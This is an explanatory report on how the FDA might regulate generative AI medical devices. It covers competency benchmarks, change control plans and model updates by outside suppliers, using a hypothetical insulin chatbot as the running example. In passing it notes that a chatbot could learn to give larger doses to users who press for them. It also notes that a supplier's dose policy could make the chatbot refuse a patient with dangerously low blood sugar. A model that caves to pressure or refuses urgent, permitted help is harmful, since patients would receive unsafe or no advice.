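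Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent takes ten steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete all ten correctly only about 90% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. A company would therefore have to test whole tasks as well as single steps. It could also introduce faults on purpose, such as making the laboratory system return another patient's result, and check whether the agent detects the error before it orders treatment.

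A human checkpoint before irreversible steps is so far only an idea for a benchmark. Covington notes that the FDA does not propose a separate framework for AI agents.

### Do exam scores predict clinical performance?

The comparison with doctors assumes that a test-taker who does well on an exam will also do well in the clinic. *An evidence-traceable benchmark* tested ten language models on 1,536 items that physicians wrote in Chinese at three levels of realism. A score of 1 means a model met every criterion.

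| Type of item | Range of scores across ten models |
|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standardized clinical scenarios | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real-world laboratory scenarios | 0.182–0.447 |

In the real-world scenarios, the models were fairly good at identifying the relevant clinical information, averaging 0.77, but averaged only about 0.16 at matching it to the right evidence and at making recommendations. The models' ranking also changed from one level to the next, so a buyer who chose the top scorer on the knowledge test might not get the best model for patients.

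A model could lose points for failing to connect a sensible answer to the evidence the graders expected, so the low scores don't mean that the advice was usually dangerous. The study also doesn't measure patient outcomes. But it is direct evidence against substituting a knowledge exam for a test of the clinical task, even with recent models. Medical exams rely on the fact that very few human doctors would know 98% of the guidelines but rarely be able to apply them.

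Older work supports this. Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment based on medical students' practical exams, in which models that did well on multiple-choice questions struggled with more complex clinical scenarios. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites four further health care studies that found a large gap between evaluation and deployment. It attributes the gap partly to tests that leave out long conversations and messy questions. It also argues that no benchmark can test some assumptions, such as whether a good score on a stand-in measure means a good outcome for a patient.

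#### Leaked and worn-out tests

The FDA raises three problems with public benchmarks: contamination, saturation and a lack of representativeness. Contamination means that the test questions were in the model's training data, so its answers may be memorized. Developers often can't tell whether this has happened. Garcia and colleagues describe a programming study in which small changes to a public benchmark cut the scores of 51 models by an average of 39.4%. That suggests many of the models were overfitted to the original questions, though the size of the drop may not carry over to medicine.

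A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model gets nearly everything right. The guideline questions above are a good example, since the best and worst models' scores differed by only 0.022.

These problems complicate an idea that Innolitics finds attractive, a common exam that would let reviewers compare devices from different companies. Public questions will leak into training data. Keeping the questions secret would require someone independent to protect them and replace them as guidelines change, and would give companies less chance to challenge a bad one. Shared tests would still help address a complaint that CTA, a trade group for technology companies, made in an earlier letter to the FDA. It said that no standard protocols existed for proving that generative tools are clinically valid.

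Better statistics can help a little. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) uses item response theory, a method from human testing that accounts for the difficulty of each question, so its results are more informative than a percentage of right answers. But the paper warns that these estimates are not sufficient evidence for clinical use, and that companies could misuse rankings in their marketing.

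### Objections to the competency-based approach

The law firm Katten calls the approach "novel" in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, but Lenz argues on the FDA Law Blog that benchmarking and clinical confirmation "essentially describe verification and validation", which device makers already do. Verification checks that a product meets its specifications, and validation checks that it meets users' needs in its intended use. Lenz worries that new names will confuse companies when they document their tests, especially if generative AI is only one of several functions in a device.

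Her description is fair, and Covington describes the paper similarly but doesn't treat this as a fault. It reads the paper as a sign that the FDA does not plan a separate standard of evidence for generative AI, which should reassure companies. The list of ten elements is still useful under either name, because a maker of conventional software would have had no reason to test for emotional manipulation or excessive refusals.

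Because the methods are familiar, they also help answer a legal objection. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. The agency has left that question open. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before sale appear to fit within existing processes, which seems right if they are verification and validation under another name. A license to practice would be much harder to fit into device law.

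The Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it could imply that a system has general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of particular tasks, such as gathering information, identifying treatment options or recognizing when a patient needs urgent help. It also wants the FDA to develop the standards with industry and standards bodies. The two sides largely agree on the tests, since the FDA's elements include most of these tasks and makers would choose among them by intended use. But the Chamber is right to object to the word. Guideline knowledge was a poor predictor of performance on realistic cases, so "competency" could mislead doctors and patients into assuming that a system with one ability also has others.

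Lenz's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that the FDA's paper doesn't discuss how to write design inputs for a product whose outputs vary. Design inputs are the written requirements that a device must meet, and companies are supposed to derive pass marks from them. She thinks this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or testing. "Gives safe advice about insulin" is too vague to test. A usable requirement for the insulin chatbot might be that when a user reports a dangerously low reading, its next reply must explain how to treat it and must not recommend more insulin, with no more than 1 failure in 1,000 such conversations. The company could test that with about 3,000 failure-free runs. It would then have to write requirements for users who mention the low reading only in passing, and for every other situation it considers important, before it knew which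 situations would come up.

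## Which changes can a predetermined change control plan cover?

Suppose the insulin chatbot has passed its tests and gone on sale. Its maker will soon want to change something, perhaps a confusing question or outdated advice. But the FDA's decision covers only the version it reviewed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. This approach suits a hip implant, the example in ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*, much better than software that a company can update overnight.

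### When does a change need a new submission?

The maker of a 510(k) device must file a new 510(k) before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change to its intended use. The rule for PMA devices is stricter. With some exceptions, the maker needs a PMA supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even slightly. Both rules appear in FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024).

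The manufacturer can make other changes without asking the FDA first. It records them in its quality system, the set of procedures it must follow when it designs, tests and produces a device. Manufacturers of PMA devices also report these changes to the FDA periodically. The manufacturer decides whether a change needs a submission, using separate FDA guidance on software changes, but the FDA may disagree.

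Correcting a spelling mistake on the insulin chatbot's help page would need only a record, while doubling the largest dose change the chatbot can recommend would need a new 510(k). Many changes fall between these, and the word "could" makes them hard to classify. In a conventional calculator, a programmer can usually trace which results a line of code affects. A language model processes all its instructions before every reply, so a sentence telling the chatbot to sound friendlier might also make it more likely to agree with a user who wants extra insulin.

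### What goes into a plan

A PCCP lets a device maker agree with the FDA in advance on some changes that would otherwise need a new submission. Changes that wouldn't need a submission, such as spelling corrections, don't need a plan. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, the maker needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The agency may require the plan to include labeling, performance requirements for the changed device, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended. The FDA can also authorize plans through De Novo, under a different section of the Act.

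The FDA first issued its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024. The National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the current edition to 18 August 2025, exactly a year before the discussion paper. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends the same three parts that the agency explained in 2024.

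The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker should also state how often it expects to make them, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every user will get the same version.

For each change, the modification protocol describes the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how the maker will release the change, including what it will tell users. If a changed device misses a pass mark, the maker should record the failure and drop the change, unless it can trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

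In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own, then considers how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of making them all.

The FDA expects the maker to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose the chatbot recommends a safe dose in 98% of a set of difficult test cases, and the plan lets each update score up to one percentage point below the version before it. After eight updates the score could be 90%, even though every update passed. If each update also had to score within one point of the original, no update below 97% would pass.

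### What limits does the FDA set?

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the 510(k), De Novo request or PMA, and it must be satisfied with every change the plan lists. In a 510(k), it treats the plan as one of the device's technological characteristics. It expects to examine the plan mainly when deciding whether the differences between the device and its predicate raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. An overambitious plan could therefore delay an otherwise ready device. If problems with the plan remain, the FDA may authorize the device once the maker withdraws the plan. Changing an authorized plan generally requires a new submission.

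Every planned change must keep the device within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA also generally expects no change to the indications for use, which name the condition and the patients the device is for. The agency thinks most changes to the indications would be hard to judge in advance, but it may accept some, such as adding a compatible device.

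A competitor that uses the chatbot as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA authorized, before any changes under the plan. It can use an updated version only after the FDA clears that version in a later 510(k). Without this rule, a version the FDA had never examined could become the standard for new products.

The guidance illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices, including these three:

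| Device | Change within its plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital software that warns when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
| Software that analyzes skin lesions for clinicians | Adding two smartphones whose cameras meet minimum specifications | Adding a heat-sensing camera, or releasing a version for patients |
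| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining for higher sensitivity; adding X-ray machines | Also detecting collapsed lungs |

In each case, the maker needs a new submission because its plan didn't list the change, but this doesn't prove the FDA would reject a plan that did. The agency might have accepted the heat-sensing camera if the maker had described how it would test the camera. The version for patients would be much harder to include because it introduces many new risks.

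The maker also has to carry out a listed change in the way its plan describes. In another example, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The company needs a new submission, even though the plan listed the change. Departing from the plan generally makes the device legally adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA may respond with a seizure or an injunction.

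### Six changes to the insulin chatbot

None of the FDA's examples involves a generative model, so applying the guidance to the insulin chatbot takes some guesswork. The answers below assume that the FDA cleared the chatbot through a 510(k) and that each change would otherwise need a new 510(k).

| Change | Could a PCCP cover it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded system prompt | Probably, if the plan limits what the rewording can touch | Inference |
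| Updated guideline in the reference library | Probably, if the dosing advice stays the same; doubtful if it changes | Inference from the ventilator example |
| Fine-tuning on new conversations | Yes in principle | Guidance on retraining, though not on language models |
| New language | Possibly, if the plan names the language | Inference |
| New patient group | Yes for a group the label already covers; almost certainly not for others | Guidance |
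| Continuous learning in use | The FDA will consider automatic updates, but a plan is unlikely for a model that changes without a test | Guidance for the first part, inference for the second |

A system prompt is the standing instructions the maker gives the model before each conversation. A plan that allowed "improvements to the prompt" would be too vague under the current guidance. The maker might instead plan to reword the questions about missed doses and illness while leaving the dosing instructions unchanged. It could run the old and new prompts on the same test conversations and check that the doses still agree. Since the chatbot may give different doses even with the same prompt and conversation, the maker would first have to run the old prompt several times to measure how much the doses normally vary.

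The reference library contains the documents that the chatbot searches before it answers. A new edition of a treatment guideline might only reorganize the text, which would be easy to test. But if it recommended smaller dose increases for older patients, some of the right answers in the test would change, and the maker would be in much the same position as the ventilator company. The maker might avoid this by writing a protocol that requires a panel of clinicians to re-mark the test cases whenever the guideline changes. The FDA already wants makers to explain how their data will keep up with clinical practice, but it hasn't said that it would accept test answers that haven't been written yet. Waiting for a new clearance is also risky, because patients would get outdated advice in the meantime.

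Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected examples, has better support in the guidance. Retraining on new data from the same patient population, with the same type of input, is a standard use of a PCCP. But old conversations only show what the chatbot recommended, which may have been wrong, so clinicians would have to judge the doses before the maker used them for training. The maker would also have to keep its test conversations out of the training data. Fine-tuning can also alter replies on subjects that the new examples never mention. The FDA expects makers to test what they meant to improve and retest anything else the change might affect, which for a language model could be almost everything.

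A Spanish version of the chatbot would keep the same intended use. The closest example in the guidance is the skin-lesion software, whose maker could add smartphones that met minimum specifications. The chatbot's maker could set a minimum score for Spanish conversations, but a language is much harder to specify than a camera. Spanish speakers may describe low blood sugar in ways that a translated English test would miss, so a convincing plan would include tests with Spanish-speaking patients. A plan covering every language the model can use would be much harder to justify.

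The guidance is clearest about patient groups. Suppose the chatbot's label covers adults of any age, but the maker had little data on people over 80 when it applied. The maker could plan to collect more data and improve the chatbot's performance for them. Adding teenagers or people with type 1 diabetes would call for a new submission, because it would extend the chatbot beyond its intended patients.

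"Continuous learning" can describe a system that retrains itself every night, runs a fixed set of tests and releases the new version only if it passes. The FDA is open to plans for such automatic updates and suggests setting clear boundaries on what they can change. The term can also describe a model that changes as people use it, without being tested before the next patient uses it. That would be hard to square with a protocol that requires testing before release. It would also be dangerous for insulin dosing, since the chatbot might learn to recommend larger doses to users who press for them.

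A fixed dosing formula like UpDoc's would make most of these changes easier to plan. The maker could show that a new prompt or language doesn't change the dose calculation, but it would still have to retest the conversation around that calculation.

### Few AI devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, used FDA databases to identify 794 AI-enabled devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43, or 5.4%, had an authorized PCCP. The first plan in their sample dates from the third quarter of 2023, although the FDA had authorized a few before the study period.

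The team also checked what each plan contained. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports these results:

| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

These figures cover only what was reported publicly, so a plan may include elements that its public summary leaves out. Among the plans that described how the company would notify users, 70% relied on changes to the labeling or instructions, 33% on messages in the device's interface and 30% on direct correspondence. Just over half used at least two methods. A patient who uses an insulin chatbot every day is unlikely to reread the instructions, so labeling alone would be a poor way to announce that the chatbot's advice had changed.

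Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices, but they don't know the cause. They found that companies with different levels of experience could generally get a plan authorized, which is some evidence that inexperience isn't to blame. They concluded that there must be "unidentified barriers". ArentFox Schiff argues more broadly that regulating AI throughout its life cycle raises barriers to entry and concentrates the market. That could still be true if small companies can get plans authorized but struggle to pay for the testing and monitoring that follow.

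There are more ordinary explanations. The FDA published its final guidance almost two years into the three-year period, so many companies in the sample had to apply without it. Some may not have expected to make major changes, and others may have decided that a future 510(k) would be less work than predicting their changes and writing a protocol for each. The study counts only authorized plans, so it would miss any that companies proposed and then withdrew to get their device through review.

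Generative AI doesn't explain the low uptake, since almost all these devices use conventional AI. If makers of bounded image-reading tools rarely use PCCPs, makers of generative devices probably won't rely on them without more help from the FDA.

### Re-running the premarket tests after a change

In the discussion paper, the FDA is considering using a device's premarket competency assessment as the baseline for later changes. According to Hall Render, the maker could retest the device on the same abilities after changing the model, prompt, retrieval method or guardrails. WSGR adds that makers could retest on a schedule as well as after events such as a change to the underlying model, with performance thresholds set beforehand.

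Innolitics, which sells this kind of testing, compared a PCCP with "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". In test-driven development, programmers write the tests before the code that has to pass them. The comparison is good because the FDA can examine the tests for a future version before that version exists.

Those tests still have to be large enough to detect harm. Suppose the insulin chatbot makes a harmful error in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. A benchmark of 3,000 conversations would then contain three such errors on average. Chance alone will sometimes produce more, so an update can pass with up to six under the plan. An unchanged chatbot would pass about 97% of the time, but an update that doubled the error rate would still pass about 61% of the time.

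The maker could do better by running both versions on the same conversations and asking clinicians to examine every case where the recommended doses differ. That would focus their time on the cases the update changed, but it would still miss problems that appear only in conversations outside the test.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unsafe prompt will pass the benchmark by luck. Suppose each unsafe prompt has a 5% chance of doing so. If a company tries 20 of them and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Results on a shared set of questions would not be fully independent, but the company could still choose a prompt that performs better on the test than it does with patients. In the PCCP guidance, the FDA already asks how companies will prevent this bias when they reuse test data. Prompts make the problem worse because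 a company can write a new one in minutes.

### Question 22 and the changes a maker could handle alone

A company might also want to avoid the PCCP process for minor changes. In Question 22, as Innolitics paraphrases it, the FDA asks which changes can stay within the manufacturer's quality system. According to Arnold & Porter, the options the FDA is considering range from documenting a change internally to getting the agency's authorization before making it, and PCCPs are one possible mechanism.

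The FDA could sort changes by the component they affect. For example, a company could handle a new button color within its quality system, while any change to the system prompt would need a predetermined change control plan or a submission. Companies could apply this rule easily, but it would treat a corrected comma in the prompt the same as a new dosing instruction.

A plan could instead cover any change that passes the original tests. This would be more flexible, but a maker could use a weak benchmark to justify a major change. It would also fit awkwardly with the current 510(k) rule, which depends on what a change could do, because a good test result shows only what the change did in the conversations the maker tried.

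Combining the two would be safer. The maker might make a change without a PCCP or a new submission if the altered part cannot affect the dose or the advice to seek emergency care, and the whole device still passes its tests. A reworded explanation of what basal insulin does could qualify if the dosing software is separate. In a chatbot where one model does everything, hardly any change to the prompt would meet the first condition, so its maker would need a PCCP or a new submission much more often.

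Before this consultation began, industry groups were asking the FDA to build on its existing tools. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its risk-based framework and continue adapting tools such as the PCCP, according to 24x7's *AdvaMed Unveils AI Policy Roadmap to Guide Medtech Regulation and Innovation*. CTA also favors starting with existing oversight but expects it to need "meaningful adaptation" for generative AI, whose behavior can drift and which may keep learning. CTA warned against restrictive requirements that would block new uses. Both groups would benefit from faster updates, though by asking for adaptation CTA also acknowledges that the current tools may not be enough.

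Commenters on the discussion paper disagree, and RAPS describes their advice as competing. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, providers and medical technology firms all took part. According to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The AMA, which represents US physicians, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

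If the maker is responsible for performance, as the providers argue, a hospital should not have to repeat the maker's tests every time the software changes. But the hospital would still need to know what had changed, especially if its staff had learned to compensate for a weakness in the old version. The PCCP guidance also raises the question of whether users may decline an update. Allowing this would give hospitals more control, but the maker would have to keep several versions safe at once.

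### Can a plan allow for surprises?

Without a PCCP, the maker of the insulin chatbot would need a new 510(k) for every change that could significantly affect safety. UpDoc's 510(k) took 85 days. At that pace, a company that filed its changes one after another could make about four a year, and it might wait to fix a known problem until it had several to fix at once. A plan that allows tested corrections within days could make patients safer, even if its tests are imperfect.

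A maker can foresee a change without foreseeing its effects. This can also happen with conventional AI. In the FDA's hospital example, one round of retraining unexpectedly enables the software to predict instability before it begins. The company discovers this in its own tests and must file a new submission to claim the new ability. A chatbot, however, can start using a new ability whether or not its maker claims it. If fine-tuning made the insulin chatbot more willing to answer questions about metformin, users would get that advice immediately, even though the intended use on the label had not changed.

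A plan for a generative device therefore needs tests of what the device should refuse to do, even when the planned change has nothing to do with refusals. The scope tests among the FDA's benchmark elements would do this. The PCCP guidance also states that more comprehensive testing may support a broader set of changes. If the benchmark is strong enough, a plan might set limits that every version must stay within and let the maker make any other change that passes the benchmark.

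That would suit generative AI better than a short list of changes, but it goes beyond the current guidance, which calls for specific modifications. Hall Render reports that the FDA recognizes changes to generative devices may be difficult to specify fully in advance. The agency could revise the guidance to allow broader plans, though it is unclear how broad section 515C would let them be. It would also need good evidence that the benchmark predicts performance with real patients, and that evidence is still weak for language models.

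Testing won't catch every problem, so the maker also needs a quick way to undo a change. The FDA already asks whether companies have criteria for returning to an earlier version. Prompts and reference documents are the easiest to restore because the maker controls them. The maker could also release an update to a small share of users first, although a failure that affects 1 in 10,000 conversations might not show up in a small group.

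Lenz thinks PCCPs could help with generative devices, but that the quality system rules may need updating too. Those rules rely on a design change to trigger new verification after release. A PCCP has a similar weakness, because the maker has to know that something has changed before it can run the tests, and it may not know if an outside supplier has altered the model.

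## What happens when an outside supplier changes the underlying model?

The company behind the insulin chatbot licenses its foundation model from a supplier. In a common arrangement, the model runs on the supplier's computers, and the company may never hold a copy. When a patient writes a message, the chatbot's software sends it to the supplier with the system prompt and the glucose readings, and the model returns a reply. The company decides what to send and how to use the reply, but the supplier controls the model and how it runs. Most of the supplier's other customers may have nothing to do with medicine.

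Device law still makes the device maker responsible for the finished chatbot. The discussion paper recognizes that the model's developer, rather than the device maker, may initiate a change, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In Question 24, the FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes and judge whether they affect safety or effectiveness. Covington reports that the agency mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers.

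### Updates, filters and retirements

The supplier might replace the model with a newer one under the same name. The newer model could be better on average but worse at the chatbot's job. For example, it might be more likely to accept a patient's claim that a high reading was a sensor fault, and so recommend too little insulin.

The supplier might also keep the same model but change the rules around it. Hall Render says a supplier's model can influence refusals, content policies and output format, among other things. If the supplier tightened its policy on drug doses, the chatbot might refuse to answer a patient whose blood sugar was dangerously low. A format change could also cause harm if software that expects "2" misreads "2–4", or rejects it and leaves the patient without a dose.

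Finally, the supplier might retire the version that the FDA reviewed. The company would at least notice this change, because its requests would fail or go to another model.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested how an update changed GPT-4 by giving its March and June 2023 versions the same questions. Accuracy on US medical licensing questions fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and the share of sensitive questions answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. Those versions are long out of date, the sensitive questions were not about medicine, and exam questions are a poor guide to clinical performance. But the comparison shows that two versions sold under one name can differ in accuracy and in how often they answer sensitive questions directly, and users would have had little reason to expect the change.

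The software around a model can compensate for some of these differences. Limbic's added software improved therapy sessions with all four language models in its study. That is encouraging for a maker that has to switch models, but Limbic's researchers knew which models they were testing. A company doesn't know this when its supplier updates the model without announcing it.

### Why change control fits badly

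Before making a change, a 510(k) holder must decide whether it needs a new submission. The holder usually proposes the change, assesses it, tests it and then releases it, but when a supplier updates its model, the release comes first. If the supplier updates the model on a Monday and the chatbot's maker finds out on Thursday, patients have spent three days taking insulin on the advice of a version that nobody has tested for that purpose.

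It isn't entirely clear how the 510(k) rule applies in those three days, since it was written for a manufacturer that decides to change its own product. An argument that the manufacturer changed nothing seems weak, because the device that patients use is different and the manufacturer answers for the whole device. A cautious manufacturer would treat the supplier's change as its own and apply the rule's test of whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer can hardly rule that out for an undisclosed change to a large model.

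Advance authorization, one of the options the FDA is considering, works only if the maker can keep the old model running until the agency decides. Similarly, the maker could list "move to the supplier's next version" as a planned change in a PCCP, with tests the new version must pass, but this helps only if the maker chooses when to move. The maker would also have trouble describing the change in the detail the current guidance recommends, because the next version may not exist yet and the supplier may not reveal how it differs.

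### Fixing the version

The most direct protection is version pinning, in which the device maker sets its software to use one dated version of a model instead of the newest. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate version pinning and notice of changes with their suppliers now. The company can then test a newer model while patients continue to use the old one.

Pinning the model may not prevent every change. A supplier could keep the same model but change the software that runs it, or the filter that screens messages before the model receives them. The contract would have to cover those parts as well.

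Suppliers also eventually retire pinned versions. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That year, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice before withdrawing GPT-4.5 Preview from its service. Those periods are reasonable for an office tool, but short for a medical device. If the insulin chatbot's maker had 60 days' notice, spent 30 days testing a replacement model and then waited 85 days for clearance, the same wait UpDoc had, it would have no authorized model for 55 days. It would have to withdraw the chatbot or run it on a model the FDA had not reviewed.

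The maker could prepare for this by qualifying a second model before it needs one, ideally under a PCCP that names the model and the tests. It could also choose a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) it can download and run on its own computers, so that no supplier could change or withdraw the maker's copy. The maker would then have to pay to run the model and fix security problems, and the model might not perform as well.

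Staying on an old version also carries a clinical risk. A model that makes a known mistake about kidney disease will keep making it unless the maker can correct it through the prompt or the surrounding software.

### What a contract can secure

Hall Render suggests that companies review their contracts for transparency, versioning, audit rights, notice of updates, service commitments, incident response and contingency planning. Katten gives similar advice and warns that the FDA's approach may impose requirements that extend beyond a manufacturer's own model.

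How well a notice clause works depends on how it defines a change. A supplier that agrees to announce "material" updates might reasonably consider a small adjustment to tone immaterial, even though it could change the doses the insulin chatbot recommends. Requiring notice of every change would avoid that dispute, but a supplier that adjusts its service daily would send so many notices that the important ones could be missed. A better clause might require the supplier to report any change to the model or its filters, even one it considers minor, and to keep the old version available for a minimum period.

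A small device company may not be able to get such terms, because a supplier has little reason to slow its updates for a customer that provides a tiny share of its revenue. A breach might entitle the company to compensation, but this would not reverse the harm to a patient who had received a wrong dose.

### Supplier rules in the quality system

The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR), which took effect in February 2026 and incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, already requires manufacturers to oversee their suppliers. A manufacturer must choose suppliers that can meet its requirements, and scrutinize them more closely where the risk to the device is greater. Where applicable, it needs a written agreement that the supplier will notify it before making a change that affects whether the supplied product still meets those requirements. If the manufacturer learns of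 a change, it must determine whether the change affects the device.

These rules suit a component such as a battery, which has a voltage and a capacity that the device manufacturer can specify and inspect. "Meets requirements" is much harder to define for a general-purpose language model. The manufacturer also has a duty to assess changes, but it can only do so if it learns about them. The regulation applies to companies that make finished devices and generally not to those that only make components, so the FDA would normally have to put pressure on the model supplier through the device manufacturer.

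Lenz thinks the FDA may need to update the QMSR. An update could require manufacturers to verify a device's performance on a schedule. This would help with hidden changes at the supplier, since testing would no longer depend on someone reporting a change.

### Would nightly tests catch a silent update?

In October 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether a nightly performance test would be enough to show that a cloud supplier had not unexpectedly changed a model. The consultancy, which builds such tests for clients, notes that the 2026 paper now raises the same problem with the whole industry.

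A nightly test is good at catching large changes. Take a test of 200 new conversations each night, in which the insulin chatbot normally fails 1% of the time, counting minor failures as well as harmful ones. The maker sets off an alarm if there are seven or more failures:

| Failure rate after the update | Chance of an alarm on any one night |
|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 0.4% |
| 2% | 11% |
| 5% | 88% |

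If the model did not change, the maker would still get one or two false alarms a year. If an update raised the failure rate to 5%, the test would probably catch it on the first night. If the rate only doubled, the test would take about nine nights on average to catch it. A lower threshold would catch it sooner but produce more false alarms, which clinicians would have to spend time investigating. Testing with more conversations would also catch it sooner, without adding false alarms, but would cost more.

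The calculation assumes that test requests go to the same model as patients' requests. Suppliers sometimes send only a fraction of requests to an updated model at first. If one request in ten went to the new model, a jump from 1% to 5% would look like a rise to 1.4%, which this test would usually miss. The maker should record which version answered each request, if the supplier provides that information.

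An alarm is also of limited use if the product has nothing to fall back on. The maker can restore an old prompt but not a model that the supplier has withdrawn. A product like UpDoc's could fall back on its keypad and fixed protocol. A chatbot whose language model chooses the dose has no equivalent, so its maker might have to switch off the advice and tell patients to contact their clinic.

### The foundation model master file

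All of these controls would work better if someone outside the supplier knew more about the model. The FDA is considering a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File (MAF), based on a program it already runs.

A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information about something used in another company's device, such as a material or a manufacturing process. The device maker's submission includes the supplier's permission for FDA reviewers to consult the file. The reviewers can then use the information without sharing it with the device maker. The FDA does not approve or clear the master file.

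In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc of the law firm Morrison Foerster compared the idea with the FDA's practice for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its ingredients to a drug manufacturer, but the FDA has to know them to assess a drug in that capsule. According to Innolitics, the FDA had already suggested using the master file program for a model that serves as a component of someone else's device, in minutes from a 2024 meeting about a foundation model.

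The discussion paper lists information that a model file might contain, including the model's architecture. Several other items would be useful for reviewing the insulin chatbot:

| Information in the file | Possible use in the review |
|---|---|
| Where the training data came from | Look for overlap with the questions used to test the chatbot |
| Known failures in health care | Check whether the model tends to confuse units or invent readings |
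| Benchmark results for subgroups | Decide which patients need more testing |
| Safety guardrails | Find out which requests the supplier blocks, whatever the maker's prompt says |
| Commitments to give notice of updates | Judge how much warning the maker will have |
| Availability of audit logs | Learn whether the maker could trace a bad reply to a model version |

If 20 companies built devices on the same model, the supplier could provide this information once instead of answering 20 sets of questions. Hall Render expects this could reduce duplicate submissions and make reviews more consistent.

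#### Why a file would not authorize the model

The FDA would still not authorize the model for any medical use, because a general-purpose model has no intended use of its own. Any good result in the file would also come from testing the model without the company's prompt, reference library and dose limits, so the company would still have to test the finished chatbot.

Reviewers could rely on facts about the model that the device maker has never seen, even though the maker remains responsible for managing the risks those facts describe. If the file showed that the model often mixes up two insulins, the maker would need to know that to design around it. The supplier could tell the maker directly under a confidentiality agreement, but then the file would be less necessary.

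The file would do little about unannounced updates unless the supplier kept it current. A description of the spring version is of little help in judging a device that has run on the autumn version for a month. The most useful item is therefore probably the commitment to give notice, provided the supplier must notify device makers as well as the FDA.

#### Why would a supplier take part?

The FDA doubts that many suppliers would submit a file voluntarily. In Question 25, as quoted by Innolitics, it refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Bondoc's comparison with capsules helps explain why the incentive is limited. A company that makes capsules for drugs depends on customers who need FDA approval, so it loses sales if it refuses to cooperate, but a supplier of general-purpose models can do without the device market. The supplier would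 bear the cost of preparing and updating the file, and might worry about a record of known medical failures turning up in a lawsuit, while most of the benefit would go to the device makers.

Innolitics is more hopeful because it thinks disclosure could set a supplier apart from its competitors. It suggests that suppliers put the information in their public model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits. Publishing the information would also let device makers read it. This might work for suppliers that want health care customers, but the cards would probably leave out the details that suppliers most want to protect, which are the reason for having a confidential file.

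The FDA could make a file more attractive by requiring less testing of devices that cite one, or by reviewing them faster. Less testing would be hard to justify, since device makers still have to show that the finished device works. Faster review is more plausible, because reviewers would have fewer questions about the model. The agency could also ask for more evidence or closer monitoring when a maker can't provide information about the model in its device, which would encourage makers to choose suppliers that had filed.

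### Which company should answer for the change?

Kayla Cristales, an attorney with Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that she expects the FDA to end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". If an outside supplier provides the model, the FDA would be relying on both the supplier and the device maker. The device maker can report only what it knows, and the supplier, which knows the most about the model, has no device of its own to report on.

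Vaidya reports the provider groups' argument about who is best equipped to evaluate these devices. That argument is a good reason to hold the chatbot's maker responsible instead of a doctor who prescribes it. It is also a reason to ask something of the supplier, which can tell more easily than the maker when the model has changed.

Trade groups may find it hard to take a firm position on model changes because many, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, represent both device makers and model suppliers. CTA (2025) told the FDA that its members include leading developers of foundation models, and it also speaks for digital health companies. A device maker would want long notice periods and detailed disclosure, while a model supplier would want to update freely and keep its methods secret. A voluntary file is a natural compromise, but it leaves the decision with the supplier.

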